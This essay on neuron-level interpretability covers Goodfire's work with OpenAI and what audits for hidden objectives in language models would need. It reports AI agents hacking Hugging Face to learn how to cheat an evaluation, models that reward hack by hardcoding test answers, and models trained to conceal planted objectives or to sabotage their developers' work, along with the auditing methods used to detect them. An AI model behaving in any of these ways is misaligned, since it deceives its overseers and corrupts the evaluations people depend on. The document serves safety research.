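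They then tested each community on new text in two ways. First, they switched it off, which should change the prediction a lot if the community is necessary. Second, they left it on and switched off every other MLP neuron in the same layers, except a few that are almost always active. The prediction should then change little if the community is sufficient. One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It consists of six neurons in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. With the six switched off, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". With only those six and four almost always active neurons left on in those layers, most of its predictions after "an" barely changed.

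The same method found communities of neurons for closing parentheses, copying a file name from earlier in the text, and arithmetic. One community of 42 neurons supports multiplication. Without it, the model factored 799 as 17 × 43 instead of 17 × 47.

But the successes cover a small part of what the model does. Communities of up to 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of the unexplained computations may not be sparse, and that their method may have missed others. They counted a community as explaining a layer if it passed their tests, whether or not anybody could say what its neurons were doing.

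### Needing a neuron and understanding it

The 2.9% experiment and the 23-model study both measure how many neurons a model can do without, not how well anyone understands the ones that remain. A model that could get by with ten neurons would be extremely sparse, but it would still be opaque if nobody knew what they did. Even a model that needed a million neurons might be easy to understand if most of them repeated a few simple operations.

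One of the communities that Shilov and colleagues found has eight neurons and is necessary and sufficient for a range of addition problems. Knowing these eight neurons tells a researcher where the addition happens, but doesn't help predict which mistakes the model will make if part of the mechanism fails. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work that went further with 28 neurons in the same model, and found that these fall into groups whose activations repeat at different intervals as the numbers increase. A neuron that repeats every ten numbers, for instance, carries information about the last digit. Somebody who knows this can start to predict the model's mistakes.

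Even the list of neurons may not be the only one possible. In an example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. When his team removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) raises the question of whether 17 neurons would have been enough, or four, or four completely different ones. The comparison with random neurons shows that this group matters, but it doesn't rule out other groups that matter just as much. If there are several, an explanation based on only one of them is incomplete.

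The six neurons in the "an" community make this worry realistic. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several together did a lot, which Shilov and colleagues compare to redundant voting. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them had anything to do with "an". The same problem affects tests of descriptions, because switching off a neuron with several backups causes little damage, so there is little for a good description to restore.

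Tigges and colleagues' simulation test comes closest to measuring understanding, and it could be extended to many neurons. Researchers could replace every neuron in a layer with activations that a judge estimated from the descriptions, then do the same for two layers, then ten, and measure how quickly the model's predictions got worse. Errors that are harmless in one neuron might add up, or they might partly cancel. Loss on ordinary text would be a reasonable first measure, but the double negatives are a reason to test long reasoning problems too.

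## OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

On 16 November 2026, six days after Tigges and colleagues published their technical paper, OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers would work inside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported the same day that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire. OpenAI's interest in the startup is poor evidence about neurons, but the company has some of the world's most capable models and a safety team that could try out whatever Goodfire finds in them.

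### From acquisition talks to a place inside OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) says they did this to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The Information reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were scrambling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. These talks took place in the summer, and Cammarata published his essay in mid-October, so it can't have prompted them.

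The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, a newsletter sent later on 16 November, describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire over an acquisition or a partnership, and says Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman. The price under consideration was over $5 billion. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, the report said Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be "more valuable otherwise". This could mean that Goodfire expects to be worth more later, or that it thinks it can do more good by working with many developers than as part of one, and Mowshowitz doesn't say which.

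The partnership came from a separate promise Altman made on 12 September, that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Anthropic had already made the same pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the first four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire also announced the partnership on X.

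### What Goodfire will do there

As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI describes Goodfire's assignment in only four sentences. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyze the insides of models using the company's own platform. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment".

An earlier piece, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, suggests what these words could mean in practice, using an OpenAI failure as its example. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter people extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that something felt "off", but the company learned how bad the problem was only when users complained. Monitoring could have involved comparing the model's internals before and after the update, which can reveal changes nobody knew to look for. Debugging would then mean tracing the flattery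 to particular parts of the model and particular training data. Once engineers knew the cause, they could try to remove it and check that they hadn't broken anything else.

Goodfire has already done something like this on an open model. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models along with their training data and code, described the work in September. It concerned preference training, in which developers show a model better and worse answers so it learns to give the better kind. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behavior, traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in ability.

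Goodfire's access will determine how much of this it can repeat at OpenAI. OpenAI says the four assessors get some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on what each assessment needs. These include checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI is more specific about METR, which it says can examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date, including checkpoints, records of what the model did in training, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. In its passage on Goodfire, OpenAI names no particular model, training run or data.

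The passage also doesn't give the number of researchers or the length of their stay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives both, a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. The passage doesn't mention whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire, either. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, but he is judging by its terms, particularly that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in making safety improvements.

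Critics made a similar complaint about the whole program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

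These limits probably matter less for Goodfire than for the others. An auditor needs the freedom to investigate widely and ask uncomfortable questions, because the aim is to find what a company has overlooked or would rather not disclose. Someone debugging a model needs the model, its training data and an engineer who can explain them. But if Goodfire's job is debugging, people shouldn't count it as an independent check on OpenAI, however good the work is.

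### What the public will learn

OpenAI says Goodfire will "publish learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses". By early December neither company had published a safety result from the collaboration, which isn't surprising less than three weeks after the announcement.

NPR reports that all the assessors can publish once OpenAI has redacted confidential information. Confidential information could include a leaked password or an embarrassing discovery, so the rules for redaction matter a lot. Under the rules Apollo Research has described, it will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions weaken its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential.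 OpenAI's short description of Goodfire's work includes no comparable terms.

Redaction could make results about neurons especially hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't publish the designs of its leading models. inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons a model needs depends heavily on which neurons one counts. If Goodfire reported that an OpenAI model needed 5% of its neurons, but OpenAI removed the neuron count and layer layout as trade secrets, readers would learn almost nothing from the percentage.

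### Opinion at OpenAI

Altman liked Cammarata's work, and two others at OpenAI, Adam Majmudar and the researcher who posts as roon, had welcomed the essay.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher whom The Information lists among the subjects of its newsletter, has been much less optimistic about the field. In 2024 he said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the danger of superintelligent AI, quotes the remark and credits Gao with pioneering work on interpretability. Gao was speaking two years before the essay, so he wasn't responding to Cammarata. The two positions are also compatible, since Gao, like Jacob Hilton, was talking about whole networks rather than single neurons. Altman acknowledged in 2024 that the field did not understand its models,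 which may help explain why a researcher with good news caught his attention.

The word "controversial" in The Information's headline seems fair. One OpenAI employee called the research a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch. The dispute is more about how far Cammarata's findings in image models extend than about the findings themselves.

### What a frontier model could add

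So far, Cammarata and his colleagues have published evidence only from models that anyone can download. Goodfire could now find out whether its techniques also work on a leading laboratory's secret model designs. Even a yes or no would be useful, because the models that worry people most are the ones outsiders can't inspect.

OpenAI also has records of serious incidents. Outsiders can read about the Hugging Face attack, but to study what happened inside the model, they would need the agents' full transcripts and the model itself. With those, Goodfire could run the transcripts back through the model, record which neurons were active in the steps before the attack, and switch some of them off to see whether the model still attacked. Researchers working on open models usually have to set up artificial situations in which a model misbehaves. The model may recognize these as tests, or the researchers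 may unwittingly build in the kind of misbehavior their tools are good at finding.

Checkpoints would help test recursive generalization, Cammarata's account of how neurons grow offshoots. In a frontier training run, Goodfire could pick neurons early, predict what each would branch into, and see whether it did. Ai2's fully open models already allow some of this, and anyone can check the results, which is a great advantage. But they are far less capable than OpenAI's models, and new problems may appear only in very capable models.

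However, Goodfire could do a great deal of good at OpenAI without showing that neurons are readable. For example, its September study examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect that signal while the model works. A probe is a small classifier that can combine thousands of a model's activations, so it might catch cheating very reliably even if every neuron it used were unintelligible on its own.

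OpenAI's description of the assignment mentions "model internals" but not neurons, so Goodfire can use any method that works. If Goodfire reports a success, the result's bearing on Cammarata's hypothesis will depend on which tool produced it. The fairest test would give two teams the same problem, one with neuron descriptions and the other with probes or sparse autoencoders, and compare what they found and how long they took.

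### Goodfire's stake in the answer

Goodfire sells a platform called Silico. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its first customers included the healthcare startup Prima Mente, whose model detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the scientific literature had not linked to the diagnosis. Goodfire's *announcing our 50m series a* lists Anthropic among the investors in that funding round, so OpenAI has given access to a company that its main rival partly owns.

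In promoting Goodfire, Glein, Tu and Sirenko of the investment firm DFJ Growth name Cammarata among the leading researchers it has attracted, and describe the company as building "the control layer" that will let people engineer AI systems. An essay announcing that neural networks are easier to understand than anyone thought helps such a company, whatever Cammarata intended. If Anyone Builds It recounts an earlier case in which Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, overstated to the US Senate how well AI is understood and later acknowledged, when pressed, that his claim wasn't true.

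None of this makes Cammarata wrong, and his incentives are mixed. If neurons can be read directly, a rival with enough AI agents can read them too, without buying anyone's specially trained second model. Cammarata also volunteers many details that someone making a sales pitch would leave out, such as how much his 90% figure depends on which activations are included.

Outside replication would matter even if Goodfire had nothing to sell, because a search through this many neurons is bound to turn up coincidences. Suppose a team looks for neurons that were unusually active just before an agent broke its rules, and each unrelated neuron has a one in a thousand chance of looking suspicious by luck. In a model with 459,000 neurons, about 459 unrelated ones will look suspicious. If a second team repeats the search on fresh incidents, the expected number of unrelated neurons that look suspicious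 both times is about 0.5. The second search will remove nearly all the flukes, but not the neurons that are active for an uninteresting reason, such as responding to network addresses. A company hoping to impress a customer has less reason than an outside team to run that second search.

Some of this checking has begun for open models. Shone and Dunlap reached partly similar conclusions with their own tests on a Llama model, though in a fellowship program run by Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire. Readers can't tell what stake inneratom-ai might have, because the name is a pseudonym. Neither point is very worrying, because anyone who doubts the results can download the same models and repeat the measurements.

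Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with OpenAI's models, so the public would have to take Goodfire's most informative tests most on trust. OpenAI's researchers provide a partial safeguard because they can check Goodfire's findings and would gain little from a debugging tool that didn't work, but they can't easily reassure people who also distrust OpenAI. Goodfire could help by running the same procedure on an open model and publishing the code, so that others could at least test the method. OpenAI could also let METR or Apollo Research, whose staff will already be in the building, repeat a sample of the experiments and publish whether they got the same results.

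## What a safety audit would need from readable neurons

An auditor often doesn't know whether anything is wrong with a model, whereas an engineer debugging one usually knows what went wrong and wants to know why. The hardest thing to look for is a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it to its users or developers. Since 2025, researchers have practiced on models in which they planted such objectives, so they can check whether an audit reached the right answer. These exercises give a fairly concrete idea of what auditors would need from readable neurons.

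### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes the trial Amodei cited, in which teams at Anthropic looked for a planted flaw. The flaw concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example, that they favor recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide these beliefs.

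The resulting model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, an auditor had to discover that these seemingly unrelated quirks had one motive, which was to do whatever the model believed would score well. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams discovered this without being told what to look for.

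Some teams used interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to the training data that caused it. Sam Marks, who led the 2025 study, has since pointed out that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was a good baseline in the same game. He takes this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized.

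Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave it to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Both semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to winning.

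Anthropic removed the auditor's access to the training data when it tested natural language autoencoders in 2026. In practice, the data behind a hidden objective might be extremely rare, or there might be no particular data to find. These autoencoders use two copies of a language model. One turns a set of activations into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training favors text that allows an accurate reconstruction. An auditor with this tool found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% without it, even when other interpretability tools were available.

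An audit that succeeds 15% of the time doesn't offer much reassurance, even if the fivefold improvement is impressive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never gives false positives. If the audit finds nothing, that chance falls only to 8.6%. For it to fall to 1%, the audit would have to detect about 91% of hidden objectives.

### Audits on many models

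A tool might do well on one test model by luck, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests, or writing code that passes tests by storing the expected answers. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose these behaviors. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

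| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work entirely from outside the model. Text completion, for instance, drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text, where it may reveal what it has learned not to tell a user. Tools that use the model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confessing. On models with the tougher training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat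 alone.

This counts somewhat against the view that internal tools matter most when a model is hiding something. One explanation is that the test models were still fairly easy to expose by talking to them. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audited models with planted biases in clinical settings, found that success from the outside correlated strongly with how readily a model stated its bias (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). If future models say less about their biases, outside methods should get worse and internal ones would compare better.

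The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they are doing, which makes methods that examine their internals more valuable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published the same month, gives this worry as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't verbalize and finding the causes of incidents.

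### Reading the neurons that matter

Cammarata estimates that 2 to 4% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B are not yet understood. The model has 64 layers, according to the specifications listed by Partimus, and 25,600 MLP neurons in each layer, so the numbers are:

- 64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons
- 1,638,400 × 2 = 3,276,800 poles
- 2 to 4% of these = 65,536 to 131,072 poles not yet understood

The large number of unread poles might not matter. Suppose a hidden objective depends on 20 poles, and the unread 3% are scattered at random. An auditor could then read all 20 about 54% of the time and at least 17 more than 99% of the time, so the objective would be hard to hide.

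The unread poles may not be scattered at random. Agents work out what a pole does largely by studying what activates it, so they have little evidence about a pole that responds only to a rare situation. A dangerous behavior that appears only in rare situations might rely on such poles. All 20 could be unread, and since they make up only 0.0006% of the total, the coverage figure would look the same whether or not they were read. Even if researchers could read 99.9% of the poles, about 3,300 would remain unread.

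*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an informal study of the small model Gemma-2-2B, found sets of neurons that are causal choke points, so changing a few of them changes the model's answer. Its author is fairly confident that these choke points exist, but less confident that people can make sense of them.

A more useful figure would therefore weight poles by their effect on the behavior under investigation. An auditor could rank poles by their influence on a suspicious answer and report what share of the top thousand nobody can read. Cammarata's optimism would carry over to audits if that share were 3%, but not if it were 40%, even though his overall figure could still be correct. This would take more work on larger models, which inneratom-ai found need more neurons for each token. It would also leave out the attention layers, which have no neurons of this kind.

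### Proving that a neuron causes the behavior

Suppose the auditor of the 2025 model notices its habit of adding chocolate to recipes and finds a neuron that fires whenever the word appears. The neuron might cause the habit or only respond to the word. The usual test is to switch the neuron off. If 30 of 50 recipes contained chocolate before and 10 of 50 do afterwards, the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, too large to put down to chance. The auditor should also switch off some random neurons to check whether any damage to the model would have the same effect.

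Goodfire's researchers have used tests like this throughout their work, so this is the requirement they come closest to meeting. Because they found backups, an auditor should switch off neurons in groups as well as one at a time.

However, the auditor has shown only what causes the model to recommend chocolate. A neuron that represents chocolate would pass the test, because a model that can't represent chocolate is unlikely to recommend it. To find the motive, the auditor would have to look for neurons that affect many quirks at once. If switching off one small group made the chocolate recommendations, requests for tips and strange code all less frequent, without making ordinary recipes and programs worse, that would be strong evidence of a common cause.

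The auditor also has to see the behavior before testing what causes it. The chocolate habit showed up in any recipe, but if a model misbehaves only in some unusual situation, the auditor can't measure anything until somebody finds that situation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows how much easier the job is once the situation is known. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and they already knew which prompts would bring each objective out. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each objective and ranked its features by how much more active they were when the model displayed the objective than in control conversations. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run, and for the dessert objective, the text that activated that feature most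 named the dessert.

### From thousands of descriptions to one goal

Auditors still have to form a hypothesis from good descriptions of neurons, and they often fail to form the right one. In one AuditBench model, the planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed almost directly to this behavior. But the auditing agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues call an agent's failure to use relevant evidence from its tools a tool-to-agent gap.

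The gap isn't limited to internal tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it identified only one saboteur in its overall reports because the evidence got lost among many milder signs of misbehavior. A human who read the most suspicious conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

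An agent that can miss clear evidence of sabotage among 2,100 conversations could easily miss a faint pattern among three million neuron descriptions. Goodfire's papers offer some ways to shorten the list, such as grouping neurons that work together. None of them yet tests whether someone can identify a model's goal starting from the descriptions.

Shone and Dunlap come closer to what an audit needs. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose) with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that the comparison helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. Some of their methods use only the weights, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which prompt will trigger a behavior. This is the best evidence so far that neurons are useful in an audit.

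The method needs an earlier version of the model, without the unwanted behavior, for comparison. Developers keep earlier versions, but if an objective emerged gradually during a long training run, the comparison would also show everything else the model learned in that time. The planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to spot, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

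There are also alternatives to neurons at this step. *Diff Mining* compares the words that a model favors before and after fine-tuning. On the 52 planted beliefs, it picked out individual beliefs and also their shared theme, since "AI" appeared several times among the top words. Natural language autoencoders turn activations directly into sentences, which can state a motive when a list of neurons can't. But the sentences are sometimes false. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation, and a false claim about a motive is harder to catch than a false detail like that. More training won't necessarily help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that all its measures improved early in training, but that some auditing abilities could get worse if training went on for long.

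Neurons might be most valuable as a check on such sentences. An auditor who reads that a model is adding chocolate to please its graders could look for neurons related to grading and see whether switching them off affects the recipes. A simpler check would be to tell the model that reward models now penalize chocolate. The model might add chocolate because it has learned that recipes contain it, because it believes that users like it, or because it believes that reward models do. Only the third explanation clearly predicts that the model would stop adding chocolate after being told this.

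### Inputs nobody has tried

Four days after Goodfire published its technical paper, testingthewaters objected on LessWrong that the value of the descriptions depends on the text used to build them. A description built from familiar text might be accurate on other familiar text but fail in the unexpected situations that matter most for safety.

The Colorado neuron with the rare tornado mode shows how this could happen. If the researchers had used a dataset without weather reports, they would probably have labeled the neuron "Colorado", and the label would have passed every test on that dataset. Shone and Dunlap mention a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

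A larger collection helps less than one might expect. If a function never appears in ten billion tokens, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its frequency is at most about three in ten billion. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day could still encounter it about 300 times a day. This bound also only holds if users write the same kind of text as the collection contains, and someone trying to make a model misbehave will write different text.

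testingthewaters suggests five kinds of text for a harder test:

- invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens and phrases, which are odd strings that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and constitutions, the documents developers use to shape a model's conduct
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. This standard is good and surprisingly hard to meet. For example, a neuron that fires on requests for bomb-making instructions is of little use to an auditor who can see the request.

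Goodfire can point to its input synthesis test, in which text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than any text in the company's collection. Descriptions that only summarized the collection would be unlikely to do that, so they apply to at least some new text. Because a neuron's output weights are the same for every input, a correct description of what it adds to the residual stream should also hold even for gibberish.

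Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from the original training, which also supports Goodfire's position. If models respond to strange situations by combining old functions too, most labels will still apply. An auditor would know most of the functions but would have to work out how the model had combined them.

This answers the objection fairly well for the labels but much less well for the model's behavior, where Hilton's doubts about how much researchers understand still fully apply. Input synthesis can also miss things because it pushes a neuron harder in the direction its description already covers. It could keep producing inputs about Colorado and never produce one about a tornado. Goodfire could settle much of this by repeating its description tests on the five kinds of text. If the scores stayed high on jailbreaks and invented patterns,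 the objection would be much weaker.

### Removing the objective

An auditor who has found the objective will want the developers to remove it. Switching off the chocolate neurons would stop the model from adding chocolate to a salad, but it might also ruin the model's recipe for chocolate cake. The model would still aim for high scores from reward models and would still have the other 51 false beliefs about how to get them.

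Cammarata's theory suggests that switching off a neuron will often have side effects, because it removes the neuron's offshoots as well. Someone who switched off his Titanic neuron to keep the ship out of a model's output might also make the model's answers about steam engines worse. Developers would at least know where to look for the damage, which they wouldn't if neurons were arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

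When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models toward honesty, the models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The agent then pursued false leads, so honesty steering did much worse than ordinary chat. A developer who judged the technique by the number of confessions would have thought it worked well.

A behavior can also disappear from tests while its cause remains. Shone and Dunlap studied public models whose developers had used "unlearning" methods to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how. This use of neurons is encouraging because testing only the model's answers would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. Developers could check a repair in the same way, by looking at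 whether the neurons behind a hidden objective have changed or whether the model has only learned when to suppress them.

### The 2025 results for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders had earlier raised similar hopes among interpretability researchers, many of whom had spent years on them by 2025. A Google DeepMind team that included Smith, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. The test included requests disguised by jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training, as well as innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding passage contains.

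They compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model. The probe was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector based on the single best feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts should have been harder to fool with a new jailbreak.

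The features did help the researchers notice flaws in their data, such as harmful and harmless prompts that differed in whether they ended in brackets. But the researchers thought they could have found these flaws in other ways, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from around the same time, similarly found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that they had tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew, and that it recovered 9% of them.

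Marks disputed what the DeepMind result showed. He argued that even if an autoencoder found every concept in a model perfectly, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. The experiment would then be evidence about that way of building detectors, or about interpretability more broadly, and not about autoencoders in particular. Nanda replied that his own pessimism came from the combined evidence of several failed applications, and that a really good method shouldn't need such a long search for a use.

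Reading neurons directly avoids one problem with autoencoders, which lose information when they reconstruct a model's activations. Smith and colleagues found that even a linear probe did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded relevant information.

"Harmful intent" is a human category, and a model may have no single feature or neuron that matches it. A probe can combine thousands of weak signals that someone reading only a few neurons would miss. This may be why Shone and Dunlap's neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. But neurons can be read without labeled examples, which matters in an audit because nobody has labeled examples of a goal that hasn't been found yet.

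For the same reason, a neuron doesn't have to beat a probe at detection to be worth reading. Marks has argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, "vague interpretability should already be useful". By that standard, Goodfire's methods can be tried on an audit before it explains the last 2 to 4% of poles. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their agent and their models, including versions based on Qwen3-14B, which is in the same family as the model Cammarata audited. Someone could give the agent neuron descriptions as an extra tool and see whether it beats the best outside method on the same models. That method scored 58% on the Llama models. A fair trial would withhold the version of the model from before fine-tuning, include some models with no hidden behavior, and concentrate on models that learned their behavior from example conversations and then had the tougher training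 against confessing. On the Llama models of that kind, none of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues tried beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.
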